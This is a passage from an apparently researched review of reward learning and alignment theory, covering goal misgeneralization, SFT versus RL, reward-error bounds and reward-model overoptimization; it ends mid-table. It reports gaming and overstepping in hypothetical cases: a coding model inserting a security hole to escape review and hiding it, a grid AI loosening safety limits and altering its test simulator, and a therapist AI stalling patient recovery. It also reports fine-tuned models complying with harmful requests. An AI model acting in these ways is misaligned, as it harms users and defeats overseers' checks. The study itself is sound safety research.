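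This resembles the robot rewards that Tien and colleagues studied, which also predicted new data well while relying on the wrong features. To find the right features, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of the features. They compared the subsets by asking the demonstrator about states where the resulting policies disagreed, or by trying the policies and measuring the true reward. When it used the demonstrator, the method needed far fewer answers than DAgger. But like DAgger, the method needs information that the original recordings do not contain.

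### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The stuck Mario and the car that waits forever fit the view that imitators fail by blundering, although a blunder can still be dangerous, as when a car never brakes. Optimizers, by contrast, fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even when the reward is correct.

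Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

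The agent sometimes picks up the coin by accident, so success rates need a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, by comparing how well an agent's path fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits an arbitrary rule for acting. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent that walked to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorized one route and got lost from a new starting point.

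The calculation identifies goal-directed behavior, but the goal can be hard to determine. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the end wall" fit the training levels equally well. The agent had learned both, in different parts of its network. The part that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the part that chooses actions kept the agent moving through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. A reward function fitted to the agent's training behavior could equally well have rewarded reaching the coin, reaching the wall or moving right.

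The reward in CoinRun was right, so the failure came from how the network generalized. A network trained by imitation can make the same kind of error. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give an example that involves no reward. They prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In every example, the computer asked the user for two unknown values before answering. Gopher asked the right number of questions when expressions had one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 and then answered correctly. It had competently continued the pattern as though the task were to ask at least one question.

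In another of their examples, an agent trained by reinforcement learning had to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, an expert partner always knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent followed that partner too, even though it could observe its penalties. It accumulated a large negative score, whereas an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck.

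Both training methods can produce both kinds of failure. The outcome depends more on which abilities still work in the new situation, and what the policy uses them for, than on the training method. An important difference remains when a machine keeps optimizing after deployment. With a wrong reward, it can keep searching for better ways to obtain that reward, whereas a misgeneralized policy carries over the habits it learned.

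### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers of language models use both approaches. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is closely related to behavior cloning. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own answers and the rewards they receive.

An influential 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, and concluded that fine-tuning memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) also found reinforcement learning consistently better for translating legal texts, and cites a medical experiment in which it scored 8 percentage points higher on unfamiliar questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional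 Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did better on new combinations of familiar elements, where fine-tuned models tended to copy the combinations most common in training.

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic puzzle or a multiple-choice question, so reinforcement learning on such tasks uses something close to the true reward. To learn whether fitting a reward is better than training a policy directly, researchers need to give both methods the same human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, did this, and began by proving that under ideal conditions it should make no difference. The best policy for a reward r, when training also favors randomness, gives each answer x a probability proportional to exp(r(x)). For any two answers to the same prompt,

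log π(x) − log π(y) = r(x) − r(y)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only such differences, so a policy's log-probabilities can serve as a reward. Fitting the policy directly to the comparisons therefore produces the same policy as fitting a reward and then optimizing it, assuming that training is perfect and that the policy and the reward model can represent the same functions.

In practice, fitting a reward model first helped. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize texts with two methods, using the same human comparisons and the same optimizer. One method fitted the policy directly to the comparisons. The other fitted a reward model, used it to rank 25 summaries of each text, and trained the policy to favor the top summary over the bottom one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the method with a reward model had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether it used all the human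 data or only part of it.

They tested several explanations and found most support for the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well as one of equal size. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point for two-word summaries, which are nearly as easy to write as to judge. It disappeared when the score was word overlap with a reference summary, since anyone who knows the reference well enough to score by it could write it out. This supports Ng and Russell's claim that a reward can be a more compact description than a policy. But they tested the models on the kind of task used in training, so the result is little evidence of how the models would do on new kinds of task.

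Two studies from 2026 test transfer to new tasks and dispute the idea that imitation merely memorizes. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 math problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model had improved at math but had gained little elsewhere, and on some tests it had got worse, as earlier researchers had found. With eight passes, several of the other scores fell at first and then rose above their starting level. The final scores depended heavily on the data:

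| Training data | Math | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Math with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Lower-quality math solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

Even training on the arithmetic game improved performance in coding and science, which suggests that the model had learned general habits such as checking its work and backtracking. Weaker models trained on the same data tended to copy the length of the reasoning without the benefits.

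Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* and argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair. Their reinforcement learning run generated eight answers per math question, while ordinary fine-tuning used one. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one answer per question did worse. Fine-tuning came close when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000. It did about as well as reinforcement learning when about 98,000 incorrect answers were added, perhaps because wrong answers often contain sound intermediate steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rare solution methods, which were useful on other tasks.

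Fine-tuning overtook reinforcement learning when 90% of the answers it trained on came from the model that reinforcement learning had trained and 10% came from a larger model. This is good evidence that imitation can pass on general skills, but weaker evidence that it could replace reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning had trained the model that supplied most of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the original model scored 9.2, the model trained by reinforcement learning 45.7, and one fine-tuned on single answers from the larger model 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the lowest score probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than poor reasoning, which makes the averages harder to interpret.

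Most of these tests measure whether a skill carries over, but a model can also apply a skill to something it should not do. Ren and colleagues also gave their models harmful requests and found that fine-tuning on math with long reasoning made them more likely to comply. Their reasoning would include a justification, such as that the request was "for educational purposes", before the harmful answer. Safety fell much less when the training data contained the same solutions without the long reasoning. The models had learned only by imitation on math problems, and the training that improved their coding and science also made them worse at refusing harmful requests.

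## Does a good fit limit the loss after optimization?

Developers usually test a fitted reward by measuring its error on data similar to the data used for the fit. This kind of test is informative for imitation because Ross and Bagnell's bound converts an error rate into a limit on lost reward. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a similar limit exists on the regret of a policy trained on a fitted reward, but it usually requires a fit far more accurate than anyone could achieve.

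### How small the error has to be

Fluri and colleagues work with state-action pairs, meaning a situation together with what the agent does in it. The error of a fitted reward is its average distance from the true reward over the pairs in the data, as a share of the range of true rewards. They put regret on a scale too, with 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. If the data give every possible pair some probability, a small enough error keeps regret below any chosen limit. The error is small enough if

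error < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (probability of the rarest pair) × (regret allowed)

With γ = 0.9, returns can span at most ten times the range of rewards, so the first two factors multiply to at most 0.71. Suppose they reach that maximum, the rarest pair has a probability of one in a million, and the regret allowed is 0.1. The tolerated error is then 0.71 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or about 7 in 100 million.

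A simple argument gets close to this figure. Suppose the average error is 5 in 100 million. At worst, all of it comes from the rarest pair, and the fitted reward there is off by 5% of the reward range. No pair can be off by more, so the fit misjudges every policy's return by at most 5% of the range of returns. The policy that looks best may be overrated by 5% and the best policy underrated by 5%, so regret is at most 10%. Fluri and colleagues use a finer argument to raise the tolerated error from 5 to 7 in 100 million, and they show that it cannot be raised by more than another factor of √2.

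The guarantee therefore requires the reward to be nearly right everywhere. A chatbot can give so many answers that most have a probability far below one in a million, and the allowed error shrinks in proportion to that probability.

### How rare behavior defeats a fixed error level

In practice, developers accept a fitted reward if its average error is below some fixed level, such as 1%. Suppose a bad policy's actions make up only 0.5% of the data. A fitted reward could give those actions the maximum reward and be correct about everything else. Its average error would be at most 0.5%, so developers would accept it.

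Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The reward model learns to penalize harmful answers in ordinary styles, but its data may include none with a cat emoji in place of every space. If it wrongly favors that style, its measured error hardly changes, but training can lead the chatbot to exploit the mistake. Developers could add that style to their data, but if harmful answers come in 100 styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less. A reward model could be wrong about that entire style and stay within a permitted error of 1%, so no choice of data makes every acceptable fit safe.

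Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, reach a similar result by counting the possible states of the world. In their example, a machine controls two railway switches, which can leave the tracks in four states:

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
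| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine is right about three states out of four, but a strong enough optimizer always causes the crash. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and one wrong value among them could still be enough to cause it. The problem is somewhat less severe if people consider some states perfect, because a wrong value can then at most tie with the correct values at the top of the scale. The theorem shows that such a machine could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one.

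### Why a penalty doesn't remove the problem

Developers of language models normally add a KL penalty, which subtracts more from the reward the further training moves the model from the original. With penalty strength λ, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(fitted reward / λ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are worth 1 and almost all the others are worth 0. One terrible answer, which the chatbot gives once in a million answers, is worth −1, but its fitted reward is 4. The fitted reward is correct for every other answer.

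| Penalty strength λ | Good answers | Terrible answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.003% | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.07% | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 24% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 87% | −0.73 |

A penalty of 0.5 works well here only because the error isn't larger. If the fitted reward for the terrible answer were 8 instead of 4, the chatbot would give that answer 68% of the time at the same penalty. Human comparisons would barely reveal the difference between 4 and 8, because only about two in a million would include the terrible answer.

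Fluri and colleagues proved more generally that, for any penalty strength and any fixed error level, the penalty fails to protect against the worst policy if the data contain too little of what that policy does. In the usual way of training chatbots, the penalty fails if every prompt has some bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They also proved that if the data cover everything and the error is small enough, training with the penalty produces a policy with less regret than the original one, provided that the original left room for improvement.

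Other bounds take into account how far the policy actually moves. *How to post-train on a surrogate* proves a limit that, slightly simplified, is

regret ≤ (1 / 2λ) × (largest increase in any answer's probability) × (variance of the fitted reward's error)

The regret here includes the penalty. The increase is relative to the data that people labeled, and the variance is measured on the same data. In the last row of the table, the terrible answer becomes about 870,000 times as likely. The variance of the error is only 25 in a million, but the limit is 54, which is useless when true rewards lie between −1 and 1. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar amplification factor. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that no learning method can avoid such amplification in the worst case.

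Taylor's quantilizer limits the factor by never making any action more than 1/q times as likely. Developers can also reduce it by changing which answers people label. Suppose that 100 bad answers have a combined probability of one in 1,000, a judge overrates all of them, and each label corrects the judge's rating of only the labeled answer. By the formulas in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, even 71,000 labels on typical answers would probably leave enough bad answers uncorrected for strong optimization to find them. About 1,540 labels would probably correct all 100 if the labeled answers were drawn from a distribution designed to cover every answer that optimization might favor. To design that distribution, however, developers must assume that the true reward lies within a certain distance of the judge's, which they usually can't verify.

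### When a reward confuses means with ends

The errors in these examples are arbitrary, so training might not produce them. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an error that human judgments tend to cause. People like to see progress, so a reward fitted to their judgments may reward steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself.

Their example is a circuit of three states, like the one in Van Roy's lecture notes: a common state where the agent spends most of its time, an intermediate state where it can stay or move on, and a terminal state with the prize. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 30 chance of leaving the common state at each step, and the true rewards of the three states are 0, −1 and 20, respectively. A full circuit takes 32 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.59 per step.

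Suppose the fit assigns the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the fitted reward, a circuit earns 21 in 32 steps, or 0.66 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The optimizer stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step. An agent completing the circuit spends only one step in 32 in the intermediate state, so over typical behavior the error averages 0.3% of the range of rewards.

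Any fitted value above 20/31, or about 0.65, has the same effect. If the agent could leave the common state immediately every time, the fitted value would have to exceed 10 to have this effect. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is this sensitive when the agent can't often revisit the high-reward states but can easily revisit a low-reward state that leads to them.

Unlike a state's reward, its value includes the reward the agent can expect afterwards. In this example, the intermediate state's value is 17.8 higher than the common state's, because the agent is about to receive 19 in two steps instead of the usual 1.2. A fitted reward that is 91% true reward and 9% value is enough to keep the optimizer in the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if the prize is large enough and the wait in the common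 state is long enough.

Potential shaping also adds a bonus for reaching promising states, but it is harmless because it subtracts the bonus when the agent leaves. The fitted reward in this example adds the bonus again at every step.

Reward learning can produce the confusion even with unlimited data. Marklund and Van Roy had proposed in 2024 that people who compare two short clips of behavior judge each by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the value V of the state where it ends:

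P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ( [rewards in clip 1 + V(end of clip 1)] − [rewards in clip 2 + V(end of clip 2)] )

The usual formula leaves out the value V. If people choose by bootstrapped return and an analyst fits the usual formula to comparisons of single steps from the same state, the fitted reward equals V plus a constant. The intermediate state's fitted reward is then 17.8 higher than the common state's, although its true reward is 1 lower. With longer clips, the fitted reward mixes reward and value.

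This is misspecification, which a better behavioral model could reduce. An analyst who used the bootstrapped formula could attribute part of each choice to what people expected to happen next, but would need a way to learn those expectations. Marklund and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate means from ends perfectly, and their example suggests an imperfect separation may not be enough.

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with fitted rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ended the game, so the agent could collect that reward only once, but nothing limited how long it could stand at the top of the ladder. The trained agent stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding and didn't catch him.

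In practice, the worry is about systems whose success would end their work. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. A reward fitted to transcripts of good therapy might reward each short success, and a cured patient would provide no more of them. The AI would then earn the most reward by keeping the patient at the one-minute stage. They acknowledge that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

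### When optimization leaves people worse off

Regret compares a policy with the best one available, so high regret doesn't mean people would have been better off without the machine. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead compares the result with the state of the world before the machine started. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs.

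One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the others at 6.8 each, so utility is 17.6. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5. But the objective keeps rising until revenue and engagement are at 7.1 and the others are at 0, which lowers utility to 14.1.

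The damage stops there, because reducing an attribute below zero would free no more resources. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the damage can grow without limit. First, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, the machine must be able to push some attribute outside its objective low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing every objective that leaves out an attribute eventually takes utility below any given level, whatever method the machine uses.

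A case that fails the first condition is harmless. Suppose a woman has $10,000 in two bank accounts and cares only about the total. A machine that maximizes the balance of one account can drive the other deep into debt without affecting her. Now suppose the attributes are income and health, that they can add up to at most 10, and that utility is −2^(−income) − 2^(−health). At 5 each, utility is about −0.06. A machine that maximizes income might move them to 20 and −10, where utility is about −1,024. If health couldn't fall below 0, utility would never get much worse than −1, so the second condition matters too.

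Cross and colleagues report an objection by Neth (2026), who found the result insightful but thought it considered too few kinds of objective. An objective might include every attribute but simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues found conditions under which such objectives can also be catastrophic, but this doesn't mean that all of them are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that two precautions help. The first is for the machine to leave unchanged every attribute its objective doesn't mention. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, provided the objective assigns the other attributes the same value people do. But it is hard to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep updating the objective so that it always includes the attributes they currently care about most. If the machine doesn't waste resources and changes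 the world slowly enough for people to react, this guarantees improvement for as long as those attributes matter more than the ones left out. Combining both precautions leads to the best possible state if each new objective includes the attributes that matter most and least at the time.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make a broader claim about objectives that score outcomes rather than actions and that designers fix before the machine learns about its environment. They argue that if the machine is capable enough, almost any such objective leads to catastrophe unless the designers have supplied an enormous amount of information about what they want.

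They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between two reference points. The first is the best expected performance of a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or what people want. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second is the best expected performance of a machine with a perfect model of its environment that maximizes a reward unrelated to what people want. Such a machine might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

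Let t be this threshold, and let b be the performance of the machine with the unrelated reward plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the chance that a capable machine could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taking the outcome for which this chance is highest. To perform at or above the threshold, the objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [ t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)) ]

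bits of information about the true reward. The part in brackets is a KL divergence, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each acceptable outcome has a one in a million chance of being possible, the objective has to identify roughly a million of them to be reasonably sure of including one that is.

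For example, with t = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the requirement is about 4 million bits. A yes-or-no judgment supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million judgments, which is a lot of work, though the result would fit in half a megabyte. The requirement could be much larger for an AI that maintains a company's software, where Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that p might be one in millions or billions. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the theorem doesn't show that the requirement can't be met in practice.

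The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Ng and Russell argued for fitting rewards on nearly the opposite grounds, that a reward is a compact description that carries over to new cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes in known groups, with equal rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that this may not reduce the requirement much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But the extension doesn't allow for general rules that apply across a vast number of groups, such as that people dislike pain.

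Another assumption is that what people value is unrelated to which outcomes are possible. This is doubtful because people evolved to want the oxygen around them, an example Marklund and colleagues themselves use in a later paper.

They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If the policies that look equally good in advance really differ, then however little information the objective contains, some objective and some limit on optimization will do better than the policy chosen without any knowledge. They limit optimization with a KL penalty. The chatbot in the penalty table follows the same pattern, doing best under moderate optimization and worse than the untrained model at the weakest penalty. But the theorem shows only that a suitable limit exists, and designers would still have to find it without observing the true reward directly.

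### The revised definition of catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy replaced both reference points in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026). They had come to think that the machine with an unrelated reward was a poor standard, because what it would achieve depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious.

The new upper point is baseline value, the value of what happens if nobody deploys the machine. The new lower point is orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences. To make this precise, they choose the probability distribution over courses of events that the shortest computer program can describe, independently of the true reward. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

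V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

In one example, people have been moving toward a desirable square in a small grid. The baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A machine that achieved 3.9 would undo half the benefit and be 0.5-catastrophic. One that achieved 7.7 would do slight harm, comparable to a robot knocking over a vase.

The video game Minecraft helps show why they call the lower point catastrophic. Suppose a player has spent years building a city. If every block in the world became random, the city would be gone. A malicious machine could do worse by building a city of giant spiders for a designer with a phobia of spiders, who would hate it even more than having no city. Marklund and colleagues therefore think that measures based on the worst possible policy, including the regret scale that Fluri and colleagues use, miss the main concern, which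 is a machine that harms people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

The new definition depends on the programming language, because an artificial language could make the designer's ideal city the simplest thing to describe. The paper considers such languages pathological. The revision makes little difference to the lower reference point in the March theorem. In that theorem, rewards are drawn independently, so any outcome chosen without information about people's wishes has the same expected reward, whether a machine pursued it or a simple program generated it.

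### Whether these results apply to real systems

Most of these theorems describe possible outcomes rather than usual ones. Fluri and colleagues define data as unsafe if even one bad reward model passes the test, including a model that training would almost never produce. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and he calls the results weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. But ordinary training does sometimes produce such models, as with Tien and colleagues' robot rewards.

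Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of machines exploiting faulty rewards have been harmless, like the agent on the ladder. These cases are consistent with their theory, which predicts harmless failures while machines are weak, but provide little support for it, because anyone who expects failures to stay harmless would predict the same. Researchers can test part of the theory by optimizing a reward model harder and checking whether the true reward eventually falls, but a fall in a laboratory test may be far from catastrophic.

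It is also unclear whether the theory describes the systems that companies deploy. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model, so it no longer explicitly optimizes an objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a frozen system would still behave as if it were optimizing one.

Another objection is that people can correct a bad objective. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have seen it. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance, and that the first serious one might do great damage. They imagine an AI that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Because most outages are protective shutdowns, the AI relaxes the limits that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes.

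The March theorem doesn't cover objectives that people keep updating, which Marklund and colleagues recommend studying. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that updating can work well if people notice problems in time and the machine doesn't stop them from changing its objective. Both conditions become harder to meet as machines get faster and more capable.

Many people doubt that a machine could be capable of carrying out a harmful plan yet unable to recognize that nobody wants it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her AI safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) accepts that this objection defeats an older version of the worry. In 2015 she had feared that a robot told to clean a room might destroy a house of cards because it lacked the information that people cared about it, which Google's Gemini models had by 2024.

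She now worries that developers train the model to score well on a separate reward, fitted to flawed human feedback, rather than to act on this knowledge. Suppose people approve of a coding model's work whenever its changes go into use, and the fitted reward favors changes that go into use rather than changes that help. If people later check less of its work, the best plan under that reward might be to insert a security hole that lets the model release more changes without review, even if the model knows people would object.

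Dragan thinks such knowledge could make matters worse. A model that believed people wanted endless code changes would have no reason to hide them, so people could correct it. But if it knows they would object and still pursues the reward, it does better by hiding what it is doing. This weakens the argument from correction, which depends on people noticing what has gone wrong.

Developers might instead ask the model what people want and use its answers as the objective. Dragan considers this promising, but models in 2024 were too inconsistent. She asked one about a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy. It rejected the plan when asked to explain its answer, and accepted it when asked only for yes or no. Mazeika and colleagues later found that more capable models answer more consistently, which makes the idea more practical. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and a strong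 optimizer would search for the cases where they are.

Dragan also recommends that machines stay uncertain about the reward. If people approve of a little persuasion, for example, a machine shouldn't conclude that they would approve of a lot. She adds that this uncertainty can't correct systematically biased feedback, because such feedback makes the machine confident of the wrong thing.

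## How true reward changes as a reward model is optimized harder

The worst-case theorems don't establish what usually happens to true reward as developers optimize a fitted reward harder. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgments, because they would have to rate the policy's answers again at every stage of training. Most researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of human judges and treat its scores as the "true" reward.

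### A large model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton began this line of research at OpenAI with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

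They optimized a language model against each small reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Both methods shift the distribution of answers away from the original, and Gao and colleagues measured how far by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the divergence as

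KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The gold reward, measured from the original model's average, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down again. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.3 for β, best-of-n sampling gives these results:

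| Number of samples | KL divergence (nats) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.8 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.16 |

True reward peaks at d = α/2β, or about 1.67, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.8 and roughly 43 samples. At about 180,000 samples, it is back to where it started. The average fitted reward of the chosen answer keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

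Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has less support. They note that it is probably wrong near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

With the same illustrative coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at a KL divergence of about 106 instead of 2.8. The real coefficients differ between the methods, but reinforcement learning did need much more KL, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A KL limit that suits one method may therefore be far too high or too low for the other.

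Larger reward models and more data both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. This is mild evidence against the concern that more capable policies exploit a reward model sooner, though it comes from only two policy sizes.

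Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Normally distributed noise in the reward model can't explain why true reward falls. If the fitted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing a higher fitted reward still brings more true reward, just as people picked for a very high score on one of two correlated tests still do well on the other. The fall must have another cause, such as noise that is occasionally enormous, or a relation between the two rewards that changes as the answers become unusual. Gao and colleagues expect the changing relation to be the main cause. In their example, longer answers are always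 better in the data, so a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit.

### What the gold model leaves out

In one example, the language model was asked the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 samples, by fitted reward, was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The experiment treats the gold score as the true reward, so the pothole answer counts as better than "A sponge", though few people would agree.

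Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. They measured the gap between the small reward models and the gold model, and any gap between the gold model and what people want is additional.

The gold model is also consistent, unlike people. It gives every answer a single score and always prefers the higher-scoring one, so its choices never form a cycle. It is also a single judge, whereas a real reward model has to fit one reward to many raters. Some reward function therefore reproduces all 100,000 labels exactly, yet optimizing the policy against the small models still led to overoptimization. This shows that overoptimization can happen without inconsistent judges, but the experiment doesn't measure how much worse they would make it, and if people have no consistent ranking of the answers, there is no true reward to plot.

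### The same curve without a reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, which works because a policy's log-probabilities can serve as a reward. These methods can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall when they trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

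When the KL budget was loose, the models typically did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple parabola in d, so the evidence that performance rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve. The smallest models declined soonest, and the largest one showed little or no decline with IPO. A length penalty didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse, so padding was not the only cause.

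Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how much of the model's behavior the data leave undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the model starts out equally likely to give each. Two people compare the first two answers and disagree, which produces the same data as one person contradicting herself. The best fit keeps those two answers equally likely but doesn't constrain the third, which nobody judged. The trained model could give the first two answers 50% of the time each, or 1% each with the third at 98%, and fit the data equally well.

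Among models of the same size, how accurately a model's implied reward ranked pairs of summaries also had no visible relation to the quality of the summaries it wrote. Tien and colleagues had found the same thing in their robot experiments, which used separately fitted rewards.

### Why the curve turns

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric explanation of why true reward can fall during training. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. Expected return is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. Training moves the point in the direction that raises the fitted reward fastest. When the point reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

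Suppose an AI tutor has six hours with a student. Each hour of explanation has a true reward of 2 and each hour of exam practice has a true reward of 1, but the fitted reward swaps these values.

| Stage of optimization | Hours explaining | Hours practicing | Fitted reward | True reward |
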